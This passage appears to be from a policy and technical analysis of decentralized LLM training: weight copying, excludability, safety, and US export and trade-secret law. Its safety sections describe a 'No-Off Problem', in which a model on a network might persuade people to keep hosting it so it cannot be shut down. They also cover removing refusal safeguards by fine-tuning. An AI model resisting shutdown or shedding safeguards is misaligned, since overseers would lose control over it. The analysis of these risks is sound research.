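The test settings may have changed slightly after Checkpoint-Two. For example, the earlier page lists a WinoGrande score of 77.6 for Llama 2 70B. Differences of a point or two in the first column therefore mean little.

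How much a copier lost by leaving early depends on the task. HellaSwag and MMLU both offer four choices, so guessing scores 25%. Checkpoint-Two had achieved 94% of the final model's gain over guessing on HellaSwag, but only 53% on MMLU. By waiting for the final model, a copier would have gotten much broader knowledge but only slightly more plausible English. The published schedule suggests that the learning rate was still around two-thirds of its peak at Checkpoint-Two, so the checkpoint probably also had room for some easy improvement.

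Annealing took 90 rounds, or about 32 hours, and raised the MMLU score by 4.6 points. Per token, the score rose about 14 times as fast as it had between Checkpoint-Two and the end of the main phase. The other six scores each changed by less than one point, and four of them fell.

The new data probably explains more of this jump than the falling learning rate. The rate had already dropped to a tenth of its peak by the end of the main phase, and the team raised it again before the final quick decay. The main phase used only web text, whereas about 27% of the annealing text was instructions and answers and another 28% was code and mathematics. Practice with questions and answers may also have made the model better at taking multiple-choice tests. Lidin and colleagues changed the data and the learning rate together, so the two effects can't be separated using their figures.

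### The cost of finishing a copy

To repeat the team's remaining work, a participant who copied Covenant-72B just before annealing would have to train on 14.2 billion tokens for annealing and 14.8 billion for fine-tuning the chat version. The total, 29 billion tokens, is about 2.6% of the 1.1 trillion tokens in the whole pre-training run.

A participant's eight B200 chips processed 30 batches of 192 sequences, each 2,048 tokens long, in 20 minutes. This is about 9,800 tokens per second, and at that speed a single participant would need the following times:

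| Stage | Tokens | Operations | Time on eight B200 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main pre-training phase | 1.09 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 3.5 years |
| Annealing | 14.2 billion | 6.2 × 10²¹ | 17 days |
| Fine-tuning | 14.8 billion | 6.5 × 10²¹ | 17 days |

The operations column uses the same rule as before, six operations per weight per token. Annealing and fine-tuning together take about 1.3 × 10²² operations. Every participant needed roughly this hardware to join, so any of them could have left with the weights and finished the model alone in 34 days. At an illustrative rental price of $4 an hour per B200, the chips for these two stages would cost about $26,000, compared with $1 million for the whole run.

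Fine-tuning made the model much easier to use. The chat version scored 64.7 on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows instructions, and 26.3 on MATH, a set of competition problems. Llama 2's 70B chat model scored 40.7 and 10.7.

An earlier copy is worth less because more of the expensive training remains. Starting from Checkpoint-Two, the same participant would need more than two years to finish the main phase. The copier could instead skip the rest of that phase, anneal the model immediately and accept a weaker result. A short annealing phase can be enough even after a very long run. *WSM* (2025) describes an experiment in which a model was pre-trained on 7 trillion tokens and then annealed on 100 billion, or 1.4% as many.

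The 2.6% figure covers only Covenant AI's fairly simple finishing stages. Developers now often follow pre-training with long reinforcement learning, which can take far more computing. INTELLECT-3's two months on 512 H200 chips came to about 740,000 chip-hours, three times as many as Covenant-72B's entire pre-training run by the calculation above, though H200s are slower than the chips Covenant-72B used. A copier who wanted a strong reasoning model would need a similar amount of computing, as would anyone starting from a free open-weight model.

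### What the copier may lack

Finding the right data to finish training would have been a small obstacle for someone who copied Covenant-72B. The main phase used a public collection of web text, and participants downloaded their training data ahead of time, including the annealing data if they stayed that long. Someone who left earlier would have had to put together their own annealing mixture, but Lidin and colleagues published the proportions. The chat data came largely from open collections.

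A coordinator who wanted to protect a model could do the annealing and fine-tuning on its own machines with private data. Participants would then have only the unannealed model. In Covenant-72B's case, their copy would have scored 4.6 points lower on MMLU and almost the same on the other tests, before any annealing of their own. Better private data could widen the gap.

Lacking the optimizer state matters less. A follower who reconstructs the weights from public updates doesn't have AdamW's running averages m and v, because the nodes never exchange them. But with Covenant-72B's settings, after 100 steps less than 1% of v depends on gradients from before the copy, and far less of m does. So a copier can start with both at zero and raise the learning rate gradually while they build up. At the run's batch size, 100 steps take one participant a little over an hour. A participant who copies their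 own node already has the optimizer state.

### What early copies mean for safety

The developer of a closed model can test it after training and, if the tests go badly, train it further or withhold it. When every participant receives the weights during training, a coordinator can run the same tests, but participants will already have copies before anyone sees the results, even if the law requires testing before release.

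Testing checkpoints during the run helps only partly, because someone who copies a checkpoint can improve it afterward. A test just before annealing would have missed the 4.6-point rise in Covenant-72B's MMLU score over the next 32 hours. To measure how capable a copy could become, the coordinator would have to anneal and fine-tune a separate branch from each checkpoint it tested. Each branch would take 2.6% of the run's compute, so ten such tests would add about a quarter to the total.

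Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, suggest releasing open-weight models in stages to reduce their risks. Developers would first give people partial access, watch for unexpected uses and adjust their plans before publishing the weights. This can't work in a data-parallel run, where the participants have full access from the start.

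A coordinator also cannot recall a model that turns out to be harmful. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month.

The copies are also base models, which have not been trained to refuse dangerous requests because developers usually add that training after pre-training. A base model is awkward to use because it tends to continue a text rather than follow instructions, but anyone who fine-tunes it into an assistant can leave out the refusal training. When Lidin and colleagues fine-tuned Covenant-72B, they listed data for conversation, code, mathematics, science and agentic tasks, but no separate category for safety.

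If the coordinator plans to publish the model anyway, an early copy is only slightly more useful to someone who wants a model that won't refuse harmful requests. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight models to disable their safeguards, and Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo the safeguards of any model. Copying the base model only saves an attacker that step. Copying matters more if the coordinator planned to keep the model closed. It could otherwise have checked who its customers were, filtered their requests and banned abusers, but those controls work only while the model runs on the owner's servers.

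Filtering the training data is a more promising safeguard because its effects are already in the weights when someone copies them. If a model is never trained on detailed material about biological weapons, an early copy lacks that knowledge too. Casper and colleagues describe mixed evidence. In some studies, filtering greatly reduced models' knowledge of dangerous biology. One of these studies used a method that took less than 1% of the training computation but also removed many harmless documents. Another study found filtering ineffective for gpt-oss. A determined copier can also train the model on the missing material, though this takes data and effort.

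Casper and colleagues also stress the benefits of open weights, which spread control over AI more widely and let outsiders do safety research. Safety researchers could use public checkpoints like Covenant AI's to see when a model acquires an ability.

### What outlasted Covenant AI

On 9 April 2026, soon after publishing the 72B model, Covenant AI announced that it was leaving Bittensor, the blockchain network it had used for the training run. According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, wrote that Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves still controlled the supposedly decentralized network. Dare accused Steeves of cutting off token payments to the parts of Bittensor that Covenant AI ran, called subnets, and of retiring their infrastructure. Steeves did not address the accusations but predicted that the episode would lead to subnets that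 "run headless".

Neither side could control the weights by then. Lidin and colleagues state on the model's page that Covenant AI had already published them under the Apache 2.0 license, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute them. An unrelated Hugging Face account also hosts a copy of the chat version, *Covenant 72B Chat*, which people could still download if Covenant AI deleted its own files.

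The network also kept training models. TAO Daily, a trade site that covers Bittensor, reports in *Teutonic Is Live. Const Is Cooking* that Steeves relaunched Covenant AI's main subnet four days later under the name Teutonic. Dare still held the subnet's ownership key, and Steeves warned people not to buy the subnet's token while Dare held it. The former coordinator therefore kept some power over the subnet's money, but this did not stop others from training there. In TAO Daily's *Subnet Owners Respond to the Covenant Exit*, the co-founder of another subnet said that decentralized training on Bittensor "continues with or without Sam".

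Teutonic replaced joint training with a contest. Participants download the current champion model, train it however they like and submit the result. If the result predicts text better than the champion by a set margin, it becomes the new champion, and its owner collects the subnet's payments. dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* reports that one such contest ran for 70 days in the summer of 2026, with 2,163 challenges and 203 changes of champion. The best model, with 8.6 billion parameters, scored 75.3% on MMLU, compared with 67.1% for Covenant-72B. The model page does not list the training data or any check of it for test questions, so the score may exaggerate the improvement.

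The contest is also evidence that a copier can improve a model without repeating the earlier trainer's recipe. Participants chose their own data, training methods and hardware, and 203 times one of them improved on the previous champion.

But Teutonic did not continue Covenant-72B. Teutonic's first champion was a new model with 0.9 billion parameters, and Teutonic-I has a different architecture from Covenant AI's model. Covenant AI had also finished its run before it left, so nobody had to take over a model in the middle of training. The episode shows that a network can keep training without its former coordinator and that published weights remain available, but not that anyone will pay to finish a particular abandoned model.

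### The No-Off Problem

If Dare's account is right, Steeves could put pressure on Covenant AI by stopping its payments. Long, the founder of Pluralis, discusses a network on which nobody has that kind of power. A few people can cut the electricity to a dangerous model in a data center, but a model on a decentralized network keeps running as long as enough participants stay online to hold it. Long calls this the No-Off Problem and considers it the most significant long-term risk of the kind of network Pluralis wants to build.

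The argument holds even if the model is not conscious or self-directed. A model that can influence people might persuade some of them to add computers to the network, either because its alignment failed or because someone trained it to. Participants also have a reason to stay if they earn money from it. The model would shut down only if they all left at about the same time and potential newcomers turned down the income.

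Long suggests that in an emergency, opponents could sabotage a run that is still training by joining in large numbers and submitting bad gradients until the model deteriorated. This would be expensive, and it would work only if the network checked contributions imperfectly. If the checks caught nearly all bad work, the last resort might be to disrupt the physical communication lines. Better verification would protect honest participants but also remove a way to stop a dangerous run.

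Long assumes that each node holds only a piece of the model and nobody can assemble the whole. If every node that holds a particular piece leaves and deletes it, the others can no longer run the model. Full replicas are harder to switch off because one owner with suitable hardware can run the model alone. As with leaks, each additional owner worsens the odds of removing every copy. If 70 owners are each 99% likely to delete their copies on request, and decide independently, the chance that every copy disappears is only 49%. Sabotaging the training wouldn't affect copies that people had already saved.

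Despite this problem, Long argues that open participation would reduce the risks of advanced AI overall. He reasons that companies now race one another and may neglect safety, but they would gain more by cooperating if a pooled network could gather more computing power than any company. Smaller countries could help shape the models they depend on. Nobody could secretly plant harmful behavior, because everyone would know the training data and methods. Malicious fine-tuning would also be harder, he argues, because no participant could extract the weights, so changing the model would require others' agreement.

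The claim about fine-tuning does not hold for INTELLECT-1, Consilience and Covenant-72B, where every participant could change a copy without asking anyone. Long himself warns that leaked or open weights let people strip out safeguards. His conclusion therefore supports networks whose weights nobody can extract, but gives little support to the data-parallel runs that have produced most of the models so far.

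Open participation doesn't guarantee transparency. Covenant AI published its data sources and methods, but participants in Teutonic's contest each chose their own data, and the finished model's page doesn't list it. Casper and colleagues warn that when many people modify a model in turn, any of them can introduce a hidden behavior, and it becomes harder to tell who is responsible.

The argument about racing depends on scale. Long points out that Bitcoin's miners used an average of about 17 gigawatts in 2022, while the 350,000 H100 chips Meta planned to own by the end of 2024 would draw about 0.24 gigawatts. Payments can therefore attract enormous resources, but Bitcoin machines can't train language models, and no AI network has come near that size.

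### How far behind the frontier these models are

The danger from an early copy depends on what the model can do, and so far other open-weight models can do more than those trained over the internet. Clark, in *ImportAI 449*, called Covenant-72B a bit old-fashioned for 2026. He estimated that it was trained on about 160 chips, while frontier models use tens or hundreds of thousands. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open-weight models trail the frontier by 6 to 12 months. Someone who wants a capable model would do better to download one of the best open-weight models than to join an internet run and copy its weights.

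In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that internet pre-training runs had used up to 6 × 10²³ operations, about a thousandth of what frontier runs used. The largest active network, which was training Covenant-72B, was about 300 times slower than a frontier data center. If decentralized runs kept growing twentyfold a year and frontier runs fivefold, decentralized runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

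Epoch AI doubted that they would, because someone has to supply the hardware. It took two earlier projects as guides to how large such a network could grow:

- Folding@home, in which volunteers simulated proteins, reached 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second at its peak. An AI network of that speed could complete a run of about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, which is similar to GPT-4 and about 40 times as much as Covenant-72B.
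- Bitcoin's mining equipment and sites are worth about $30 billion. The same money spent on AI hardware could support a run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations, enough for a frontier model at the time.

Epoch AI concluded that the current pace could last another three to six years, which would keep training runs over the internet behind the frontier for the rest of the decade.

The 2026 runs with published figures have not kept up that pace. Pluralis-8B, which Avraham and colleagues trained on 500 billion tokens over 40 days, took about 2.6 × 10²² operations, roughly a nineteenth of Covenant-72B's total. Covenant-72B used less than twice as much computation as Consilience. If frontier runs kept growing fivefold a year, the gap in computation has widened since Epoch AI measured it.

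## Whether such a run can produce a closed model

A company that controls every node can train a closed model with data parallelism. If the nodes belong to independent owners, the coordinator can build a closed product on top of the shared model but cannot reliably keep the shared model private.

### The argument

The argument that these runs cannot produce a closed model has four steps:

1. Every node holds all the weights.
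2. The nodes belong to independent owners.
3. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the other owners' help or permission.
4. So no owner can stop the others from using the model, or charge a price that they cannot undercut.

Economists call a good excludable if its seller can keep it from people who don't pay, as a cinema can with its seats. Long and colleagues apply this idea to pooled training. People who supply expensive computing power want a return, which has to come from selling access to the model. Few customers will pay much for access if they can get the same model elsewhere for less.

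Suppose a coordinator spent $1 million on training, roughly the cost of Covenant-72B at the rental price used earlier, and hopes to recover it by selling a trillion tokens of output. That adds $1 to the price of every million tokens. If running the model costs 50 cents per million tokens, the coordinator has to charge $1.50 to break even. A participant with a copy doesn't have to recover the $1 million, so it makes a profit at 60 cents. The coordinator can match that price only by giving up most of the $1 million.

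The gap could be wider if the training network also served the finished model. Long expects an efficient data center to run a copy more cheaply than a network of scattered machines can run the original.

The fourth step does not prove that the weights will become public. All seventy owners could keep their copies private, and outsiders would have no more access than they have to GPT-4.5. The owners could also agree on a price, but each would earn more by charging slightly less than the rest, and the coordinator has no technical means of stopping them.

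### The excludability ratio

Long and colleagues measure how well a network protects its model with the excludability ratio:

E = C(M′) / C(M)

C(M) is the computation the network used to train the model. C(M′) is the computation someone needs to get an equally good model using whatever they learned by taking part, including any work they had to contribute. "Equally good" means that the two models' performance differs by less than a chosen tolerance, such as half a point of perplexity. The ratio C(M′)/C(M) is 1 if taking part gives a copier no advantage over training a model from scratch, and 0 if the copier needs no computation at all.

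In Covenant-72B, one participant processed about 11.8 million tokens per round, out of 1.1 trillion in the whole run. For someone who joined for only the final round and saved the result, the ratio is

E = 11.8 million / 1.1 trillion ≈ 0.00001

At the same rental price, that person would have spent about $11 on computing to get a $1 million model. Even this overstates the cost, because newcomers received the weights before doing any work.

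Participants who stayed for the whole run contributed far more. An average round combined the work of 16.9 participants, so each supplied about 6% of the computation. But the network paid them for this work, so their copies of the weights may have cost them nothing overall.

| How someone gets an equally good model | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Trains one from scratch with the same code and data | 1 |
| Collects the pieces of a protected split model and retrains them to fit together (test with a 1B model) | About 0.6 |
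| Contributes to every round of Covenant-72B | About 0.06 |
| Contributes to one round of Covenant-72B | About 0.00001 |
| Steals the finished weights | 0 |

Long and colleagues think a ratio above 0.1 would very likely make a copy too expensive for an attacker. This is plausible for the very large runs they have in mind, since a tenth of $500 million is still $50 million. But a tenth of Covenant-72B's cost is $100,000, which a small company could afford. Whether an attacker could afford a copy therefore depends on the run's total cost as well as the ratio.

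It also leaves out competing models. Customers compare a model's price with that of every alternative, including free ones. According to dendriteholdings' figures, Teutonic-I averaged 62% on 11 tests, compared with 58% for Covenant-72B, with about an eighth as many weights. Even if nobody had been able to copy Covenant-72B, its owner would have struggled to charge much for it once Teutonic-I was free to download.

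### One owner with several sites

The argument fails at its second step when all the nodes have the same owner. Kryś and colleagues give GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as examples of models that companies trained across several data centers. They say this is done with data parallelism, which puts a replica at each site. The companies have not disclosed how far apart the sites were. Both models are closed, because a company that owns every replica has no rival owner to undercut it.

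The techniques that make training over the internet possible also help closed laboratories. Google DeepMind developed DiLoCo, one of these techniques. Kryś and colleagues expect the largest companies to adopt any advance in decentralized training that improves on their own methods. They note that these companies could connect distant sites through the large amounts of unused fiber-optic cable across the United States. Less frequent synchronization makes such links more practical.

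A smaller coordinator could do something similar by renting machines from several cloud providers and administering them itself. The providers would have physical access to the weights, but the coordinator would not be giving copies to people who were free to use them. It would, however, have to pay for all the computing, which is the expense that pooled training is supposed to spread.

### Approved partners under contract

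A coordinator could instead admit a few companies that sign a contract not to use or share the weights outside the project. The training method allows this. INTELLECT-1 and Consilience both had whitelists, but their coordinators published the weights, so neither run tested whether partners would keep a shared model secret.

Such a contract is more likely to hold with few partners. Suppose the partners split $10 million a year in revenue equally. A partner that leaves and sells access to its own copy could earn $3 million, but has a 40% chance of paying $5 million in damages, an expected cost of $2 million, so leaving is worth $1 million on average. Each of five partners would do better by staying, since its share is $2 million, but each of 70 partners would gain by leaving, since its share is only about $143,000.

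These figures are invented, but the problem is general, because adding partners shrinks each partner's share without making a copy less valuable. The 40% may also be optimistic, because identical replicas make it hard to prove who leaked a file. A partner that openly sells access is easier to catch than one that passes the weights to someone else or uses them privately.

DiLoCo trains more efficiently with fewer replicas, so a small group of large companies would suit it. But that run would be a joint venture, and it would exclude most of the people Covenant AI and Pluralis set out to involve.

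### Finishing the model in private

The coordinator can also share the base model with participants and keep its later improvements private. Covenant AI fine-tuned Covenant-72B offline on 14.8 billion tokens, which Lidin and colleagues say also raised the length of text the model could handle from 2,048 tokens to 8,192. Participants had no copy of the resulting chat version until Covenant AI published it, so the company could have kept it private and sold access.

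Nous Research had a similar choice with Hermes 4.3, a 36B model it built on ByteDance's open Seed-OSS base. *Introducing Hermes 4.3* describes post-training the model twice, once by conventional centralized training and once on 24 Psyche nodes. The Psyche version did better on a set of tests. The company released both versions, though it could have kept the centrally trained one closed.

A thin private stage gives little protection. If finishing takes a fraction f of all the computation, and a copier has to repeat it, the excludability ratio of the finished product is about f. For Covenant-72B's fine-tuning, f is about 0.013. To reach 0.1, Covenant AI would have needed about 122 billion tokens of private training, eight times as many as it used. (A copier might also spend less than the original developer, for example by training the base model on the product's own answers.)

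Long reinforcement learning could raise f much further. If Covenant AI had given its model as much private training as INTELLECT-3 received, that stage would have accounted for about three-quarters of the total chip-hours. The final model could then be meaningfully closed, since someone with the base model would still need most of the chip-hours to reproduce it.

But a coordinator willing to do three-quarters of the work alone hardly needs the internet run, because it can download a base model for free, as Nous Research did for Hermes 4.3 and Prime Intellect did for INTELLECT-3. An internet run would help it only if the resulting base model were better than the free ones, and so far none has been.

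### Keeping full copies off the nodes

Splitting the model between owners requires a pipeline that works over slow connections and a way to stop participants from collecting the stages one by one. Long and colleagues propose regularly multiplying the weights on one side of each boundary between stages by a random matrix and those on the other side by its inverse. The two matrices cancel out, so the model works as before, but stages saved at different times no longer fit together. Pluralis has split models in its public runs, but Long and colleagues tested the matrices only in simulations on single machines.

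With encrypted hardware, chips decrypt the weights only inside a protected area and prove to the coordinator which software they are running. The coordinator releases the decryption key after checking that proof. NVIDIA builds this feature into its recent data-center chips but not its gaming cards. The protection has to withstand an owner who can take the machine apart. None of the main runs relied on encrypted hardware.

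Pluralis-8B could have been a closed model even without the random matrices. According to Avraham and colleagues, the five stages open to outside contributors held 20 of the model's 32 layers. Of the 208 clients admitted, 106 were admitted again later, so a persistent contributor might have collected several of these stages. That contributor would still have lacked 12 layers and the parts that turn text into activations and activations back into text. Pluralis had all the layers and parts, as well as the saved checkpoints.

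That arrangement protects Pluralis's control of the model, although the company says on its website that it wants models "owned by the collective". In this run, contributors had to trust the company with the whole model, much as customers of a closed laboratory do.

### How projects pay for computing

Because exclusive weights are so hard to guarantee, most projects have paid for computing in ways that don't depend on them.

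Participants in the Covenant-72B run earned Bittensor tokens, which they could keep or sell. The tokens belong to their holder even though anyone can copy the model, so a participant can earn money from training without owning exclusive rights to the result. The money comes from people who buy the tokens, who need not use the model, and the payments lose their value if those buyers lose interest.

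The rewards attracted enough participants to finish the run, but fewer than the team had planned for. Lidin and colleagues capped each round at 20 contributors and set the rewards so that slightly more than 20 would compete for the places. With fewer participants, the run needed more steps to reach its target number of tokens, so partway through they had to stop lowering the learning rate for 13,500 steps.

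Investors have paid for much of the rest. Kryś and colleagues estimated in 2025 that six startups in the field had raised about $145 million, including $50 million for Nous Research, $43 million for Gensyn and $20 million for Prime Intellect. These investors expect a return, but it need not come from selling a particular model. Weiss (2025), in *Pluralis raises $7.6 million from prominent investors to take on OpenAI*, reports that Pluralis, which had no product at the time, gave its backers shares and a right to any cryptocurrency it later issued.

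A company can also sell services around an open model. INTELLECT-1's first contributors had to rent chips through Prime Intellect's own platform, so the run brought customers to the company's rental business. A developer can host its model for people who don't want to run it themselves, but other companies can host the same model, which keeps the price close to the cost of running it.

Grants and donated computing don't require exclusive weights either, because the donor isn't buying a share of future sales. Volunteers are easy to find for a small run. Pluralis-8B had room for 60 contributors at a time, and 612 clients tried to join. Most never got in, and those that did typically waited several hours. Some volunteers may have hoped for a later reward, because Pluralis plans to share ownership.

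Frontier training uses computing power on a much larger scale. According to figures in Long's 2024 paper, the chips that Meta planned to own by the end of that year were, combined, about 300 times faster than Folding@home at its peak.

### Teutonic's need for open checkpoints

Teutonic, the contest that succeeded Covenant AI's project on Bittensor, could not work in its present form with closed weights, because each challenger starts from the current champion's public checkpoint. If a champion hid its weights, the next challenger would have to start from an older version and repeat work already done.

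The contest decides a challenge as follows:

1. The evaluator runs both models on the same 2,048-token passages and subtracts the challenger's loss from the champion's on each one.
2. It draws 10,000 random samples from these differences, with repetition, to estimate how far the average improvement might be due to the choice of passages.
3. It takes a cautious lower estimate of the improvement. By default, the challenger wins only if this exceeds 0.0015.

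If the average improvement is 0.004 and the lower estimate is 0.002, the challenger wins. If the passages vary more and the lower estimate is 0.001, the champion stays, even though the average is the same.

The winner collects payments only until someone beats it, and its improvements pass to everyone else. This let 203 improvements build on one another without participants having to trust or coordinate with each other. But the gains did not always add up. The organizers changed the test data during the contest and chose the 191st champion, not the last, as the best model.

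Participants also bear much of the risk. Only 9% of the 2,163 challenges succeeded, and the participants behind the rest used computing time without earning the champion's payments. A participant with a large improvement may be tempted to release it in several small steps to win more than once.

Parts of the contest can stay closed even when the weights are open. Teutonic-I has a permissive Apache 2.0 license, but its page does not include the tokenizer, so outsiders can't use the model properly until they find the matching one.

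### Whether free weights can pay for frontier training

Long does not think any of this can pay for frontier models. In the 2024 paper, he called it "unsustainable" to give away the results of training that costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and predicted that the practice would stop. He argued that companies that are behind release weights to attract users and developers, but must eventually earn the money back.

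Long's alternative, in *A Third Path*, is to give contributors credentials in proportion to the computation they supply. Holders could use the model or sell their access, and the network would serve the model without assembling the weights in one place. Long argues that this would let someone with a good idea and no money attract enough computing power for a frontier model. The credentials would lose their value if anyone could copy the model, so his plan depends on weights that nobody can extract.

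The other main developers want their weights to be open. Nous Research says its "one mission" is "to open-source and distribute the world's best intelligence". Lidin and colleagues published Covenant-72B's intermediate checkpoints as well as the final ones, and present open participation as a way to democratize AI development. Prime Intellect published INTELLECT-3 even though no outsider had received a copy during training, which is good evidence that the company publishes weights by choice and not just because participants already have them.

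The two sides disagree mainly about scale. Tokens, investors and volunteers have supported runs that cost around a million dollars. Kryś and colleagues counted $145 million across six companies, which had to cover all their expenses. Even the full amount would not have paid for one training run costing several hundred million.

Long's prediction has not come true so far. Within a year of his paper, ByteDance released Seed-OSS and OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b. But both companies earn large incomes from other products, which fits his view that free weights serve a wider business. Neither release shows that a network of independent contributors could pay for a frontier model and then give it away.

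Pluralis has not demonstrated its alternative either. It describes its latest listed run, the 13B test, as only a trial of upgraded software. The public runs show that strangers can train a split model together, but they have not tested whether customers would pay enough for one to reward the people who trained it.

Making weights impossible to extract also creates a safety problem. Long wrote in 2025 that his approach would make models easier to audit than publishing only their final weights, because the code, data and training process would be open. In a later paper, Long and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could inspect or disable the weights, which would prevent some safety evaluations. They suggest that participants jointly monitor the model's behavior and publish the results. Unlike a company with an ordinary closed model, the owners of such a model could not examine its weights.

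## What release rules, trade-secret law and export controls can do

A coordinator that has sent out the weights can still sue someone who misuses a copy, and a government can restrict where copies go. But most of the relevant rules are designed for an owner who holds the weights and decides who else gets them. No court or regulator appears to have applied these rules to weights shared during an internet training run, so one can only infer how they would apply.

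### Trade secrets

Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information is a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it is valuable because competitors don't know it and can't easily get it by proper means. The EU's trade-secrets directive sets similar conditions. An owner can share a secret without losing protection, as long as recipients have a duty to keep it confidential.

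A coordinator of a whitelisted run could probably meet these conditions by naming each partner in a contract, forbidding any use of the weights outside the run, requiring partners to delete their copies afterward, and recording who received which checkpoint. If a partner then sold access, a US court could order it to stop and award damages. If the misuse was willful and malicious, the court could award up to three times the damages, so $5 million could become $15 million. The coordinator could also sue a buyer who knew, or had reason to know, that the partner had no right to sell.

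In a permissionless run, the coordinator's trade-secret case would be much weaker. Anyone could register for Covenant-72B and receive the weights, so it would be hard to argue that the coordinator took reasonable measures to keep them secret. A competitor could also have obtained them by proper means, by joining the run. The coordinator could make newcomers accept confidentiality terms before the software downloads anything, but a court might doubt that promises from people the coordinator can't identify protect a secret.

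Ownership could also be disputed. The participants compute the weights together, so without a contract that assigns the rights to the coordinator, one of them could claim to co-own the model and be free to use it. Named partners can settle this in advance by signing such a contract.

Even a strong trade-secret claim becomes much weaker once the weights are public. In 2004, a California appeals court overturned an order against Andrew Bunner, who had posted a program for decrypting DVDs. The program had spread so widely before the order that the information in it was probably no longer secret. A court can't make public weights secret again, though the original leaker may still owe damages.

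### Licenses

The licenses on these models give the coordinator little to enforce. Covenant-72B's Apache 2.0 license mainly requires people who pass the model on to include the license, keep existing notices and mark changed files. CrowdGPT's MIT license requires even less.

A coordinator could choose stricter terms, such as a ban on commercial use, but would need copyright or a contract to enforce them. US copyright requires a human author, and it is unsettled whether weights qualify, since software computes them. A contract binds only the people who agreed to it, so it would not bind a stranger who got the file from a participant.

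If the coordinator doesn't know who copied the weights, it can send takedown notices to websites that host them. It can also sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to order a hosting company or cryptocurrency exchange to identify the copier. Both methods require the copier to have left a trace. After the weights of Meta's first Llama model leaked in 2023, Meta had GitHub remove a tool for downloading them, but copies kept circulating.

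### When sending weights counts as an export

US export rules apply to digital files as well as goods. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS, defines an export as any shipment or transmission out of the country. Giving technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts, as a "deemed export". (Permanent residents are not foreign persons under these rules.) If unpublished weights fall under the rules, a run like INTELLECT-1, in which nodes send checkpoints to newcomers, could involve several kinds of regulated transfer:

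- A node in the United States sends the weights to a newcomer in Germany. This is an export.
- The German node later sends them to a newcomer in Japan. This is a reexport, and the German owner is responsible for it.
- A node in the United States sends them to a machine in Texas whose owner is a foreign visitor. This may be a deemed export.

The third case depends on how the law classifies weights. Deemed exports do not include object code, the form of a program that a computer runs and people can't easily read. If a court thought weights were more like object code than technology, the transfer in Texas would not be a deemed export, but the transfer to Germany would still be an export. The updates raise the same question, since anyone with an old checkpoint can use them to calculate the current weights.

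An export needs a license only if the item, destination, recipient or purpose is restricted. No export control specific to model weights is currently in force, so most of these transfers probably wouldn't need a license. But restrictions on sanctioned countries and blacklisted companies would still apply. A coordinator can check approved partners against these restrictions, but in a permissionless run it may not know who owns a node or where it is.

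### Published weights

Export controls do not cover technology or software that is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Covenant-72B's checkpoints on Hugging Face fit this description. It is less clear whether the weights between checkpoints do. A coordinator could argue that they were public because anyone could register and download them, but a regulator could reply that a few dozen registered participants are not the public.

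A coordinator would struggle to claim both this exclusion and a trade secret. Confidentiality terms would strengthen the trade-secret claim, but they would also restrict further dissemination of the weights, so sending them to a node abroad would again count as an export.

INTELLECT-1's weights were not public during the run, but they may have qualified for another exclusion, which covers the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend and are free to publish. According to BIS, this exclusion ends once the researchers decide to keep the results private. If a coordinator made that decision halfway through a run, the next checkpoint it sent abroad could be a regulated export, but participants abroad would already have the earlier ones.

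Governments may change how they treat open models. Uren (2026) reported in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that China was considering export restrictions on its AI technology, including open-weight models. He also expected the United States to blacklist some Chinese technology companies. However, the present US rules don't apply to published weights, so a blacklisted company could still download them.

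### The 2025 rule on closed weights

The US government briefly had a rule specifically for model weights. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, published in January 2025, required a license to send a closed model's weights to any country if training had taken at least 10²⁶ operations. It exempted published weights. It also exempted closed models less capable than the best open-weight model, since an adversary could download that model instead.

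The rule made an exception for companies from the United States and 18 partner countries. But as Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains, the weights had to be in a facility that met standards for cybersecurity and staff. A coordinator might have found a few data centers that qualified, but not hundreds of volunteers who did. Moving the run abroad would not have helped, because the rule also covered weights that anyone outside the United States produced on advanced chips subject to US controls.

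Covenant-72B was far too small for the rule to apply, even if its weights had been closed. Reinforcement learning runs would have reached the limit sooner than if only their training updates had counted, because the rule also counted the operations spent generating data if more than a tenth of the training used unpublished data from a single model. In INTELLECT-2, generating answers took about four times as much computation as updating the model, so a similar closed run would have had to count about five times as many operations for that stage as the updates alone required.

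The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that the head of BIS told enforcement staff not to apply it. But the provision on foreign-made weights was still in the published regulations in August 2026.

### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, a quicker tool that tells a particular company it now needs a license. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a license before giving any foreign person, including a foreign employee in the United States, access to its Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department lifted the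 requirement on 30 June, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

Lawyers doubted that the department had this power. Anthropic's customers send prompts and receive answers but never the weights, and BIS had advised since 2009 that remote use of software is not an export. A customer sued on 23 June, arguing that the order went beyond the law.

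That objection would not help the coordinator of a data-parallel run, because its nodes do receive the weights. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls weights "the cleanest fit" for export controls. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* likewise concludes that access to weights is probably a release of technology, though it casts doubt on whether access to a chatbot is.

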